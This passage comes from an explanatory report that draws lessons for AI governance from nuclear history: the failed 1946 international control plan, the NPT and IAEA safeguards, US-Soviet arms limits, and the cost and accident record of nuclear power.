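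President Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the American proposal, largely because Congress and conservatives trusted him. Baruch introduced it on 14 June 1946, telling the commission that its members had come "to make a choice between the quick and the dead" (Williams, 2005). By then he had changed the plan. He wanted "immediate, swift, and sure punishment" of violators, possibly including atomic attack, and wanted to prevent countries from using their Security Council veto to escape it. His version also returned most mining and refining to private companies and made a survey of Soviet uranium and other resources the first step.

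OSTI's *international control*, part of a history by the US Department of Energy, describes enforcement as Baruch's one major change. The survey was arguably more important. Henry Wallace, Truman's commerce secretary, compared the negotiation to a card game in which the Soviet Union held only two cards, American ignorance of its research and of its uranium. Under Baruch's plan, the Soviet Union would reveal information about both first, and the United States could then abandon the process having given up very little.

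Baruch and the Soviet delegates argued mostly about the veto, although Acheson and Wallace both thought it hardly mattered. If a great power broke the treaty, the others would have to decide whether to go to war, and a UN vote would not settle that.

Five days after Baruch's speech, the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, made a counterproposal that reversed the order of the steps. Countries would first ban atomic weapons and destroy them within three months. National courts would punish violations, and the veto would stay. Only the United States had weapons to destroy, and historians think the Soviet government made the offer for propaganda and did not expect the Americans to accept. In December, ten members of the commission voted for the American plan. The Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which everyone understood as a veto.

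### Why it failed

Stalin had committed to building a bomb after Hiroshima, and he disliked the idea of foreign inspectors in the Soviet Union, who could have told American bombers where to strike. That fear had some basis, since several American generals favoured preventive war while only the United States had the bomb, and even the philosopher Bertrand Russell, known as a pacifist, called for the United States to threaten it. Soviet officials also expected America and its allies to dominate any international authority. *Pravda* asked why the Americans should go on making bombs through most of the transition to international control.

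Support for international control was weak in Washington too. Many officials thought only the bomb could defend Europe against a much larger Soviet army. They also saw little need to hurry. General Leslie Groves, who had run the Manhattan Project, thought the Soviet Union lacked the uranium and industry to catch up soon, but it tested its first bomb in August 1949.

Zaidi and Dafoe call the failure "overdetermined", because several of these causes could each have been enough. They doubt that cleverer diplomacy would have saved the plan. Inspections thorough enough to reassure the Americans would have exposed the Soviet Union to attack. Openness was also risky for the Americans, who had only 13 bombs at the end of 1947 and did not want Stalin to know. Zaidi and Dafoe think control would have needed a very different world, such as one where the two countries were equally strong, had fewer quarrels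 in Europe and Asia, or feared an arms race far more.

The idea of international control of nuclear weapons got surprisingly far. In 1946 the United States, then the only country with nuclear weapons, offered to give them up on certain conditions. Fear of the bomb, the recent world war and energetic lobbying by scientists had made this radical proposal respectable. But much of the support was shallow. Bernard Baruch, who presented the American plan to the United Nations, and his advisers backed international control only in a form that required little sacrifice from the United States, and they lost interest when the Soviet Union rejected it.

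This is a single case, and historians know much less about Soviet decisions than about American ones. Gromyko said forty years later that Stalin would certainly not have given up his own bomb, and that Stalin knew Truman would not give up his. If Stalin would have built a bomb whatever the Americans did, he was in a prisoner's dilemma and no inspection could have satisfied him. If he built it because he expected the Americans to keep theirs, a plan with a fairer sequence of steps might have helped. Nobody offered him such a plan, so we cannot tell from the evidence which explanation is right.

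### The bargain of the Non-Proliferation Treaty

The United States and the Soviet Union found it easier to agree on restraining other countries than on restraining themselves. By the end of 1964 Britain, France and China had also tested nuclear weapons, and neither superpower wanted West Germany or a dozen other countries to follow. They negotiated the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which opened for signature in 1968 and entered into force in 1970.

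The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty divides its parties into two classes. The five countries that had exploded a nuclear device before 1967 may keep their weapons but must not help others get them. All other parties promise never to acquire any and to accept IAEA safeguards on all their nuclear material. In return, they have a right to peaceful nuclear technology, and the nuclear-armed parties must negotiate on "cessation of the nuclear arms race" (treaty text quoted in ECFR's *From declaration to feasibility*).

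About 190 states have joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, although its terms are openly unequal. Most did not want nuclear weapons as long as their neighbours had none, so the treaty solved something like an assurance game for them. They have complained ever since about slow progress towards disarmament. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined, and all three have nuclear weapons.

Unlike the 1946 plan, the Non-Proliferation Treaty lets countries own uranium mines, enrichment plants and reactors, and relies on inspectors to check that countries use them peacefully. Oppenheimer and his fellow consultants had argued that such a system would not work.

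### How safeguards work

The IAEA checks a country's nuclear material much as an auditor checks the stock of a warehouse:

1. The government declares how much nuclear material it has, where it is, and how each plant that handles it is designed.
2. Plant operators measure everything that enters and leaves, and send regular reports. The agency can then calculate what is missing: opening stock + additions − removals − closing stock.
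3. Between visits, cameras watch the material and numbered seals close its containers. A broken seal or a gap in the recording tells inspectors where to look.
4. Inspectors visit to count fuel assemblies, weigh containers, measure radiation and take samples for laboratories, and compare the results with the operator's books.
5. Each year the agency states whether it has found any sign that a country diverted declared material from peaceful use.

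Inspectors need to know how large a discrepancy matters. The IAEA uses the "significant quantity", roughly the amount from which a country might be able to make one bomb. It is 8 kg of plutonium, or 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. Uranium-235 is the form of uranium that sustains a chain reaction, and enrichment raises its share. The Nagasaki bomb contained about 6 kg of plutonium, so the 8 kg figure allows for some losses in manufacture. Critics consider both figures too high for a country with a modern design. The agency also aims to detect a diversion before the country could turn the material into a weapon, which means within about a month for separated plutonium or highly enriched uranium.

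Accounting for nuclear material is easy at an ordinary power station, where the fuel comes in large assemblies that inspectors can count, but much harder where the material is a liquid or a powder. If a plant separates 8,000 kg of plutonium a year from used fuel and measures it to within 1%, the uncertainty is 80 kg, or ten significant quantities. At such plants the agency has to rely heavily on cameras and continuous monitoring of the process, because accounting alone could never rule out a theft.

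A bigger weakness in safeguards emerged in 1991. Iraq belonged to the treaty, and inspectors regularly checked its declared material at the Tuwaitha research centre, but they had little authority to look for anything Iraq had not declared. After Iraq's defeat in the Gulf War, inspectors with special powers from the Security Council found a large secret programme to enrich uranium, some of it at Tuwaitha.

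The IAEA's member states responded in 1997 with the Additional Protocol, a further, voluntary agreement. A country that accepts it must also declare its uranium mines, its factories for enrichment equipment and its research on the production of nuclear fuel, even if no nuclear material is present. Inspectors can visit these places at 24 hours' notice, or two hours' if already on the site. They can also wipe surfaces for traces of uranium or plutonium, which are very hard to clean away completely.

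More than 140 countries now apply the Additional Protocol. It brings safeguards a little closer to the 1946 plan, because an undeclared centrifuge factory is now a violation whatever its stated purpose. But the countries that inspectors worry about most can decline to join. Iran signed the protocol in 2003, never ratified it, and stopped applying it in 2021.

### Did the treaty slow the spread?

In 1960, presidential candidate John F. Kennedy warned that 10, 15 or 20 countries might be able to make nuclear weapons by the end of 1964. AI Safety Fundamentals' *Historical case studies of technology governance and international agreements* notes that nine countries have them today, and that only three of them acquired the weapons after the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty entered into force. South Africa built a few bombs and later dismantled them. Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan gave up the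 weapons left on their territory when the Soviet Union broke up.

Kennedy's warning was a guess, so the gap between it and the outcome is poor evidence that the treaty worked. Comparing members with non-members does not help much either. A country that doesn't want nuclear weapons loses little by promising not to build them, so members would have built fewer than non-members even if the treaty had no effect.

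In *Do Arms Control Treaties Work?* (2016), the political scientists Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu tried to separate the NPT's effect from countries' existing willingness to join such treaties. They estimated that willingness from each country's record of joining other treaties, then compared similarly willing countries inside and outside the NPT. Members were still less likely to pursue nuclear weapons. This is the best statistical evidence that the treaty itself has restrained governments. However, the finding depends on how well a treaty record reveals what a government privately wants, and only about a dozen countries have seriously sought the bomb since 1970, so a few cases could shift the result.

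Other causes contributed too, and a chapter by Rosenthal and Stern, excerpted in the AI Safety Fundamentals collection, lists several. NATO members and Japan are under American protection, so they have less need for their own weapons. Suppliers of nuclear technology refuse to sell to countries without safeguards. Bombs are expensive, and a government that tries to build one may face sanctions or attack. Israel destroyed a reactor in Iraq in 1981 and another in Syria in 2007.

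These causes are hard to separate because governments used them together. South Korea began a weapons programme in the early 1970s, when it feared that American troops would leave. The United States threatened to withdraw its support, and South Korea ratified the treaty in 1975 and later gave up the programme. The alliance gave the United States most of its leverage, while the treaty provided a standard promise for South Korea to make and routine inspections to check it. The treaty probably slowed the spread of nuclear weapons, though mainly by making the other pressures easier to apply.

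### North Korea and Iran

North Korea joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1985 and let inspectors in in 1992. Their samples showed that it had separated plutonium more often than it admitted. When the IAEA asked to examine two more sites, North Korea refused and threatened to leave the treaty. An agreement with the United States froze its plutonium production from 1994, but broke down in 2002 over a suspected uranium programme. North Korea expelled the inspectors, withdrew from the treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. Outside analysts now estimate that it has about 50 warheads. Safeguards detected the cheating in good time, but neither the Security Council nor the United States found a response that stopped it. The treaty allows any party to leave on three months' notice, so a country can import civilian technology as a member, then leave and use what it has learned to build weapons.

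In 2002, an exiled Iranian opposition group exposed a secret nuclear programme in Iran. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) describes how the IAEA then inspected, found violations and reported Iran to the Security Council, which imposed sanctions. In a 2015 deal, Iran accepted strict limits and much more intrusive inspections in exchange for sanctions relief. The United States withdrew in 2018 and restored its sanctions. Inspectors confirmed that Iran kept to the limits for about another year, after which it gradually exceeded them.

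Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025. On the day the attack began, the IAEA estimated that Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to up to 60%, according to Libnanews' *Iran* (2026). If all of it was at 60%, it contained about 265 kg of uranium-235, or more than ten significant quantities, though Iran would probably enrich it further before building a weapon. The agency has not been able to verify the stockpile since. It also has not seen a new enrichment plant at Isfahan that Iran declared on 12 June 2025. Inspectors were due to visit the plant the next day.

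A second war began in February 2026. In September, inspectors visited the Bushehr power station but no other Iranian facility, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*. That month the IAEA's board referred Iran to the Security Council for the first time in 20 years. At the board's November meeting, the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling" (Murphy 2026, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*). A few days earlier, Iran's deputy foreign minister had said that inspectors could not return to the damaged sites until the war was permanently over and Iran's conditions were met, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *غروسي يستبعد تأكيد سلمية «النووي الإيراني» في غياب المفتشين*.

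The agency says it can no longer rule out a diversion of material, but this does not prove that Iran has diverted any. Before the bombing, foreign governments knew the size of the stockpile almost to the kilogram. The attacks damaged the plants that produced it but left foreign governments uncertain where the material is. They also gave Iran a reason to fear, as Stalin had in 1946, that inspectors' reports would serve as lists of targets.

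The 2015 Iran nuclear deal suggests that inspections can work even with a deeply distrusted government, if it gets something it values for as long as it complies. Once the United States stopped keeping its side of the deal, Iran had less reason to comply. A government considering a similar deal over AI chips would have to ask whether the next American president would honour it.

### Limits between rivals

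The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty does not cap the arsenals of the five countries it allows to have nuclear weapons. The United States had fewer than 20 bombs in 1947 and more than 10,000 by 1959, and the Soviet Union followed with a buildup of its own. The world total peaked at about 70,000 warheads in 1986. It is now around 12,000, and the United States and Russia hold nearly nine-tenths of them.

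The United States and the Soviet Union first agreed to limit their nuclear arsenals in 1972, after more than two decades of an arms race. By then, two of the obstacles to agreement in 1946 had become smaller. The Soviet Union had roughly caught up, so the two sides could exchange similar concessions. Each side could also count the other's missile silos by satellite, so neither had to admit the other's inspectors. In the 1972 agreements, each side promised not to interfere with the other's satellites.

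| Agreement | What it limited | On-site inspection | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| SALT I interim agreement, 1972 | Numbers of long-range missile launchers, frozen at about existing levels | None | Expired in 1977 |
| INF Treaty, 1987 | Banned all American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km | Yes, including a permanent presence at one missile plant on each side | The United States withdrew in 2019, accusing Russia of cheating |
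| START I, 1991 | 1,600 long-range missiles and bombers and 6,000 warheads each | Yes, including short-notice visits and permanent monitoring of some factories | Expired in 2009 |
| New START, 2010 | 700 deployed missiles and bombers and 1,550 deployed warheads each | Up to 18 visits a year | Expired in February 2026 |

On-site inspection became possible when the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev accepted it in the 1980s. Under the INF Treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union destroyed nearly 2,700 missiles while each other's inspectors watched. START I went further. Wasil and colleagues describe how foreign inspectors watched certain factories around the clock and could examine every vehicle large enough to carry a missile covered by the treaty.

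The negotiators also found ways to protect secrets. To check how many warheads a missile carried, inspectors chose a missile at a base, and the host's crew removed its nose cone and covered the warheads. The inspectors could count the bulges without seeing the design. They learned whether the other side was keeping to the limit, but very little about how good its weapons were. This eases the conflict between openness and security that Zaidi and Dafoe think was so damaging in 1946, at least when a limit applies to large objects that inspectors can count.

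The treaties were only one cause of the fall in the number of nuclear weapons. The Cold War ended, and Russia could not afford the Soviet arsenal. In 1991 President George H. W. Bush announced that he would withdraw most short-range nuclear weapons, and Gorbachev announced similar cuts within days, without a treaty or inspections. No treaty has ever required the two countries to dismantle the warheads themselves under inspection. The treaties mainly added predictability. Each side knew roughly how many missiles the other would have in five or ten years, so it did not have to prepare for the worst.

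The predictability that New START provided depended on relations between the United States and Russia. The two countries stopped inspections in 2020 because of the pandemic, and Russia refused to resume them. In February 2023 President Putin suspended Russia's participation in the treaty, citing Western support for Ukraine. Both governments said they would stay within the limits, but neither could properly check the other's compliance. When the treaty expired three years later, American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons were under no binding limit for the first time in decades.

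Some smaller measures survived. ECFR notes that the United States and Russia still notify each other before certain missile launches and run centres that exchange messages around the clock. On 11 September 2001, American officials used this channel to reassure the Kremlin that they had not raised their alert level against Russia. These arrangements place little burden on either country and leave both arsenals intact, which may be why they outlasted the treaty.

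On 19 November 2026 Trump, Xi and Putin met in Shenzhen and announced a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing proliferation. They also repeated Reagan and Gorbachev's line that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought". According to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026), their statement contained no steps towards limiting arsenals or managing risks. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) reports that they set no timetable, and that Putin said nobody would be forced to comply.

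The main novelty is China's participation. Trump said that China had never before agreed to three-way talks on nuclear risks, according to TASS's *China agreed for first time for joint nuclear risks consultations*. China has long refused to negotiate cuts with the United States and Russia, whose arsenals are several times larger than its own. The Arms Control Association points out that Xi did not repeat his government's usual demand that they make deep cuts first, but an omission from one statement is weak evidence of a new policy. ECFR considers a three-way agreement to announce missile launches in advance one of the more feasible next steps, since Russia already has such agreements with China and the United States.

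China's position in advanced computing resembles the Soviet Union's position in nuclear weapons in 1946, because a limit could keep the weaker side behind. The United States and the Soviet Union overcame this problem mainly by waiting until they were equal in nuclear strength, and the Cuban missile crisis occurred during that wait.

### Helping a rival prevent accidents

Rivals have sometimes cooperated on safety without limiting their weapons. In the best-known example, the Kennedy administration deliberately told the Soviet Union in the early 1960s about the idea of permissive action links, coded locks that stop anyone from setting off a weapon without authorisation. It did so because an unauthorised Soviet launch would have been a disaster for Americans too.

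The United States was later less willing to help other countries lock their nuclear weapons. In the 1990s it spent heavily to help Russia guard its warheads and nuclear material, but refused China's request for help with locks. After 2001 it gave Pakistan equipment and training to protect its arsenal, but not the locks.

The political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues in *Keep Your Enemies Safer* (2024) that the complexity of the technology helps to explain these decisions. A government can share a simple safety idea in a speech or a document, but sharing a complicated system requires engineers from both countries to work together for a long time, because much of the necessary knowledge is practical and hard to write down. The helper may reveal how its own weapons work, and the recipient may worry that the helper is learning how to disable the recipient's weapons. American and Russian weapons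 scientists managed this kind of cooperation in the 1990s after building trust through visits and joint projects. American contacts with Chinese weapons laboratories were more limited, and accusations of espionage ended them in the late 1990s.

Four relationships with one donor cannot prove a general rule, and the donor had other reasons for refusing to help. The NPT forbids its nuclear-armed parties from helping countries such as Pakistan make nuclear weapons, and American lawyers worried that advanced locks might count as such help. Some officials also feared that safer weapons would make a country more willing to deploy them, the risk compensation described earlier. But Ding's distinction is still useful for AI. A company can publish a test for dangerous abilities, and developers in China can use it without anyone's cooperation. Helping a rival protect its models from theft would require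 access to its data centres and security systems, and American and Chinese engineers have had few chances to build the trust this requires.

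## What does the history of nuclear power show?

Nuclear power stations use the same chain reaction as nuclear bombs, and safeguards exist to keep their fuel out of weapons, but utilities build them to sell electricity. A country that restricts them gives up something useful, as it would by restricting AI chips. Nuclear power grew quickly until the mid-1980s and has grown little since, except in Asia. Some people blame the slowdown on excessive caution and others blame it on the industry's accidents, so both opponents and supporters of strict AI rules cite it.

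### Growth, stagnation and plans for a revival

According to the IAEA (2009), 374 reactors supplied about 15% of the world's electricity at the end of 1985, and 32 new ones had started up that year. But the boom in new projects was already over. Construction starts had peaked in 1976, according to the anti-nuclear campaign group WISE. Openings kept rising for years afterwards because reactors take so long to build.

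The number of reactors in operation peaked at 438 in 2002. It was 404 at the start of 2026, according to figures that RenewEconomy took from the World Nuclear Industry Status Report, an annual survey whose editors are sceptical of the industry. The IAEA's database has 415, according to the German safety organisation GRS. The World Nuclear Association, the industry's trade body, lists 442 in *Nuclear Power in the World Today*. Much of the difference comes from idle reactors, many of them in Japan, that have not run for years but that their owners may restart.

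Nuclear output has held up better than the number of reactors. The World Nuclear Association's *World Nuclear Outlook Report 2026 Full Document* (2026) reports a record 2,702 terawatt-hours (TWh) in 2025. But total electricity supply has grown much faster, so nuclear power's share has fallen from about 17% in the mid-1990s to 9%.

China accounts for most of the recent growth. pv magazine's *2024 record nuclear power output irrelevant to global energy landscape* (2025) reports that the world opened 104 reactors and closed 101 over two decades. China opened 51 and closed none, so the rest of the world had a net loss of 48. Nine of the eleven reactors whose construction began in 2025 are in China.

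Outside China, the revival of nuclear power is still mostly a plan. Thirty-eight countries have endorsed a goal of tripling the world's nuclear capacity between 2020 and 2050. The World Nuclear Association estimates that builders would have to start reactors at about six times the present rate by the mid-2030s, and that more than a third of the capacity governments want does not yet belong to any identified project. Only 11 countries were building reactors at the start of 2026, five fewer than two years earlier (Ihédate, 2026, *Nuclear World 2025 in Numbers*).

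### Why did construction slow down?

Fuel is cheap, so the price of nuclear electricity depends mainly on what the power station costs to build. Liu, He and colleagues (2025), in *Can China break the ‘cost curse’ of nuclear power?*, compared construction costs in the United States, France and China. The Breakthrough Institute's *Historical Construction Costs of Global Nuclear Power Reactors* summarises a 2016 study by Jessica Lovering, Arthur Yip and Ted Nordhaus, which covered 349 reactors in seven countries, including South Korea. Together they give very different national histories:

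| Country | Cost of building a given capacity | Explanations offered |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Rose about tenfold between the 1960s and the 2000s | Little standardisation, dearer labour and materials, stricter rules |
| France | At least doubled over the same period | Larger and more complex reactors, and a switch from an American design to a French one |
| South Korea | Fell steadily | A single utility designs, builds and runs every reactor |
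| China | Halved by the early 2000s, then stayed roughly level | Domestic parts, stable rules and cheap loans for state companies |

Lovering and her co-authors concluded that nuclear power does not inherently become more expensive over time. Koomey, Hultman and Grubler (2016), in *A reply to "Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors"*, objected that South Korea was the only one of the seven countries where costs had fallen in the modern era, and that its figures were unaudited and came from its own utility. They also objected to the use of "overnight" costs. These exclude interest during construction, so they leave out much of the expense of delays. If a utility spends $5 billion evenly over the construction period and borrows at 8%, interest adds about $1.1 billion when the work takes five years and $2.5 billion when it takes ten.

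The objections weaken the case of South Korea but not that of China, which rests on separate data. Liu and colleagues say Chinese builders usually finish a reactor within six years. French and American builders need roughly twice as long, so adding interest to the costs would sharpen the contrast. But cheap state credit also lowers Chinese costs, and private utilities elsewhere could not copy that.

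Most technologies get cheaper as more are built. Economists measure this with a learning rate, the percentage by which cost falls each time the cumulative total built doubles. *Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction* (Eash-Gates, Klemun et al., 2020) reports a learning rate of −115% for 107 American nuclear plants, which means that cost more than doubled with each doubling of cumulative capacity. Constant design changes do not fully explain this, because costs rose within all four of the most common standard designs, and in three of them the first plant was the cheapest.

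For one common design, indirect costs such as engineering, supervision and temporary buildings made up 72% of the cost increase between 1976 and 1987. The Institute for Progress links this to growing regulation, which made plants more laborious to build. A 1988 government cost database partly supports this view. It lists new rules that arrived during construction and forced builders to redo finished work as causes, along with poor planning and low morale.

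Eash-Gates and colleagues tried to separate these causes for the containment building, the airtight shell of steel and concrete that keeps radioactive material in after an accident. They attributed about 30% of the rise in its cost between 1976 and 2017 directly to safety procedures that interrupted the work. Another 30% or so came from redesign, and most of the rest from declining performance on building sites. In one survey, workers were unproductive for 75% of their scheduled hours, mainly because bad management left them waiting for tools and materials, or for another crew to get out of the way.

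The 30% figure probably understates the effect of regulation, because safety was also a reason for the redesign, and constant changes to the rules can hurt morale. It also comes from a single building that accounted for only 3–4% of a plant's total cost. But France's costs doubled under a state utility that faced far fewer legal obstacles than American companies, so reactors can become expensive without strict regulation.

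American electricity use grew by about 7% a year until the oil crisis of 1973, and utilities ordered reactors expecting it to double every ten years. Growth then slowed to 2–3% a year, which meant demand would take roughly 30 years to double. Many of the reactors on order were no longer needed, and high interest rates made them harder to finance. Koomey and colleagues note that 40% of American reactor cancellations came before the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, the country's worst nuclear accident.

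In March 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted. The containment building held and little radiation escaped. Breakthrough Institute's *Nuclear Costs Reconsidered* argues that the accident nevertheless ended American construction, because about a third of the country's reactors were still being built and their costs soared. Koomey and colleagues agree that the accident raised costs but argue that the industry was already in trouble. The timing of the cancellations supports their view. Some projects avoided delays. Builders finished St. Lucie 2 in Florida, for example, in six years, at a cost the Breakthrough Institute considers fairly competitive.

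**Public opposition.** In November 1978, before the Three Mile Island accident, Austrians voted narrowly against opening a finished nuclear power station at Zwentendorf, and it has never run. Italians voted against nuclear power in 1987, the year after the Chernobyl disaster, and Italy closed its last reactors by 1990. Opposition can be decisive where voters have a veto and the country can get electricity elsewhere. Its effect is harder to measure where protesters and lawsuits delayed projects, because the delays appear in the statistics as higher costs.

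In the United States, rising costs and weak demand had largely ended the nuclear boom before the Three Mile Island accident, which made a recovery much harder. In Austria, Italy and later Germany, politics mattered more. These differences make it hard to draw a single lesson from nuclear power's decline.

### Deaths from coal and nuclear power

Coal often supplied the electricity that nuclear power did not. Our World in Data, a research group based at Oxford, estimates that coal causes 24.6 deaths per TWh and nuclear power 0.03. One TWh is about what 150,000 Europeans use in a year.

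The coal figure comes mainly from a 2007 article in *The Lancet* by Anil Markandya and Paul Wilkinson, who estimated the harm done by air pollution from European power stations. Coal plants with modern filters have a lower death rate than this, and those without them can have a higher one. The nuclear figure is the sum of 433 deaths from Chernobyl and about 2,300 from the 2011 accident at Fukushima in Japan, divided by the amount of nuclear electricity the world had produced. Nearly all the Fukushima deaths resulted from the evacuation.

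The death toll from Chernobyl is disputed, because nobody can tell a cancer caused by low doses of radiation from any other cancer. A 2005 report by UN agencies projected up to 4,000 deaths among the people most exposed, and some critics have estimated 60,000 across Europe. The world has generated about 100,000 TWh of nuclear electricity, so even 60,000 deaths would add only about 0.6 deaths per TWh, and coal would still be roughly 40 times as deadly.

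After Fukushima, Germany immediately shut almost half of its working reactors and set a deadline for closing the rest. *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out* (Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha, 2022) used hourly data on power plants and a machine-learning model to estimate how the closures changed electricity production. Coal plants and imports replaced most of the lost nuclear power. The study estimates the cost to society at €3–8 billion a year, most of it from deaths caused by air pollution.

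The 2019 working paper by Jarvis and colleagues gave a higher figure, about $12 billion a year. Marginal Revolution's *Nuclear Energy Saves Lives* (2020) quotes the working paper's estimate of 1,100 additional deaths a year, which made up over 70% of the cost. That implies a value of nearly $8 million per death, so the total depends heavily on the value economists assign to a life. It also depends on a model of how Germany would have produced its electricity with the reactors open. If keeping them open had slowed the growth of wind and solar power, for example, the long-run cost of closing them would be smaller.

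A rough calculation suggests that the lower risk of accidents did not justify the cost of Germany's reactor closures. The world's reactors have run for about 20,000 reactor-years and had two major disasters, Chernobyl and Fukushima. At that rate, ten reactors, about as many as Germany had closed by 2017, would have an average of one disaster every thousand years. If a disaster costs €200 billion, which is close to Japan's official estimate for Fukushima, closing the ten saves an average of €0.2 billion a year. German reactors would have had to be at least fifteen times as dangerous as the historical average for the closures to be worth their cost.

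### What governments agreed after Chernobyl

The Soviet reactor at Chernobyl exploded early on 26 April 1986, but the Soviet government announced the accident only on the evening of 28 April, after a Swedish power station had detected the fallout. Five months later, governments adopted two treaties at the IAEA, one on early notification of nuclear accidents and one on emergency assistance. They could act quickly partly because experts had already drafted guidelines on both subjects, and partly because the treaties required little of them.

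The Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident requires a country to immediately tell the states at risk, directly or through the IAEA, if an accident may send dangerous amounts of radioactive material across a border. The country must report when and where the accident happened and what is known about the release. This duty does not cover accidents with nuclear weapons, though governments may report them. The Convention on Assistance lets a country ask other parties or the IAEA for help, and those asked decide whether to give it and on what terms.

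Governments took until 1994 to agree on the Convention on Nuclear Safety, which aims to prevent accidents at civilian power stations. Each party must have safety laws, emergency plans and a regulator that is effectively separate from the bodies that promote nuclear energy. Every three years the parties review one another:

1. Each government writes a report on its reactors and how it regulates them.
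2. The other parties read it and send written questions.
3. The government presents the report and answers questions at a meeting in Vienna.
4. The meeting records good practices and problems that the government should work on before the next review.

The convention provides for no inspections or penalties, so the main pressure on a government is the embarrassment of explaining a weakness to other governments.

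In 1989 nuclear operators founded their own body, the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO), which sends teams of experienced staff from other companies to examine a member's power station. The teams report to the operator in confidence, which encourages staff to speak openly but keeps the public from learning which stations are badly run.

WANO was modeled on the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which American utilities set up after Three Mile Island. INPO grades each power station, and the industry's insurer considers the grades when setting premiums. A government regulator that can shut down reactors backs this system. WANO has much less leverage over members that ignore its advice. Issues in Science and Technology argues that self-policing by technical experts is never enough to earn public trust, and INPO's dependence on a strong regulator fits that view.

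### The test at Fukushima

On 11 March 2011 an earthquake caused a tsunami about 14 metres high, which swept over the defences of the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear power station. The operator, TEPCO, had designed them for waves of less than 6 metres. The flood disabled the backup generators, and three reactors melted down.

The notification system worked fairly well. Japan informed the IAEA on the first day, and no one had to infer from fallout that an accident had happened. Other governments still complained that information was slow and incomplete, and South Korea protested in April when TEPCO released contaminated water into the sea.

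The arrangements for preventing accidents did much worse. Japan had belonged to the Convention on Nuclear Safety from the start, yet its regulator was part of the ministry that promoted nuclear power. An IAEA team recommended in 2007 that Japan clarify the roles of its safety bodies, but could not require it to. TEPCO belonged to WANO, whose reviews then focused on how well staff ran a station and gave little attention to whether its design could withstand a flood. TEPCO's engineers calculated in 2008 that a tsunami could reach 15.7 metres, but the company did not raise its defences before the 2011 Fukushima disaster, which a Japanese parliamentary inquiry later called man-made.

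Japan created a more independent regulator in 2012, and WANO began to review designs and emergency plans as well. Switzerland proposed amending the Convention on Nuclear Safety to require owners to upgrade existing reactors to limit the harm from accidents. The United States and others opposed this, and in 2015 the parties settled for a non-binding declaration. Even after a second disaster, governments would not accept costly duties that other governments could hold them to.

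Nobody knows how many accidents the reviews have prevented, because prevented accidents leave no record. Governments quickly agreed on two treaties after Chernobyl, but both dealt with what to do after an accident. A similar treaty on AI could also be easy to agree on but do little to prevent accidents.

### Is too much caution the greater danger?

In his *Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023), the investor Marc Andreessen blames the decline of nuclear power on the precautionary principle, the rule that scientific uncertainty about a serious harm is no reason to delay measures against it. He also believes slowing AI will cause deaths.

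The German study is good evidence that caution can cause deaths, because a government that looks only at the danger of one technology may choose a more dangerous substitute. However, Germany closed reactors that had run for decades. The AI equivalent would be banning a model that hospitals already use successfully, not delaying the training of a model whose abilities nobody knows. It is also much easier to estimate what replaces a terawatt-hour of nuclear electricity than what the world would lose if a new AI model came a year later.

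Nuclear power's low death rate is partly a result of its precautions, so it does not prove that they were excessive. Three Mile Island had a strong containment building, which Chernobyl lacked. The cost studies suggest a narrower lesson, that rules raise costs less when they are stable. American builders had to tear out work when requirements changed, while China kept its rules steady and repeated its designs. A government planning safety requirements for AI data centres could reduce the cost by settling them before companies start to build.

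### Can one accident discredit an industry?

The AI researchers whose work Hatz reviewed draw a different lesson from nuclear power, which is that developers need a safety culture. In such a culture, people habitually put safety ahead of output and report problems without fear. Some researchers want AI companies to decide in advance which incidents they must report. This would avoid a weakness of the notification convention, under which the country responsible judges whether an accident is serious enough to report. Others look to nuclear liability law, which makes the operator responsible for damage and usually requires it to carry insurance, but often caps what it has to pay.

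The Fukushima accident hurt nuclear companies that had no part in it. Within 14 months Japan had stopped all its reactors, and world nuclear output fell sharply in 2011 and 2012. Germany closed reactors that belonged to other companies and faced no risk of a tsunami. Good safety culture at a German power station did not protect it from the consequences of TEPCO's failings, which gives companies a strong reason to police one another. Doing so through INPO seems to have been good for business in the United States as well. After INPO was created, American reactors ran for a growing share of the year, though utilities also had commercial reasons to improve.

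An accident can discredit an industry in some countries but not others. After Fukushima, China sped up its adoption of advanced safety features, then continued building reactors. Governments retreated most from nuclear power where they had to answer to frightened voters and could buy other fuels. An industry can also lose the public's trust without a disaster, as the makers of genetically modified food did in Europe.

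Leading AI models have fewer substitutes than nuclear power, and governments see them as a source of national strength, so a serious accident might lead to less restraint than Fukushima did. After the attack on Hugging Face, Anthropic postponed a training run, which is much milder than closing half an industry. AI companies that expect an accident to ruin them have a reason to be careful. That reason largely disappears if they expect to keep their customers and government support whatever happens, and regulators would then have to give them another reason to be careful.

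## What does the dispute over genetically modified crops show?

Genetically modified (GM) crops are plants whose genes scientists have altered in the laboratory, usually to make the plants resist insects or survive weedkiller. In the late 1990s these crops lost most of their European market, although nobody had shown that eating them harmed anyone. Farmers in the Americas kept planting more of them. In the debate on AI, some people cite this history as a warning against needless caution, and others cite it as proof that the public can stop a profitable technology.

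### The scientists' pause

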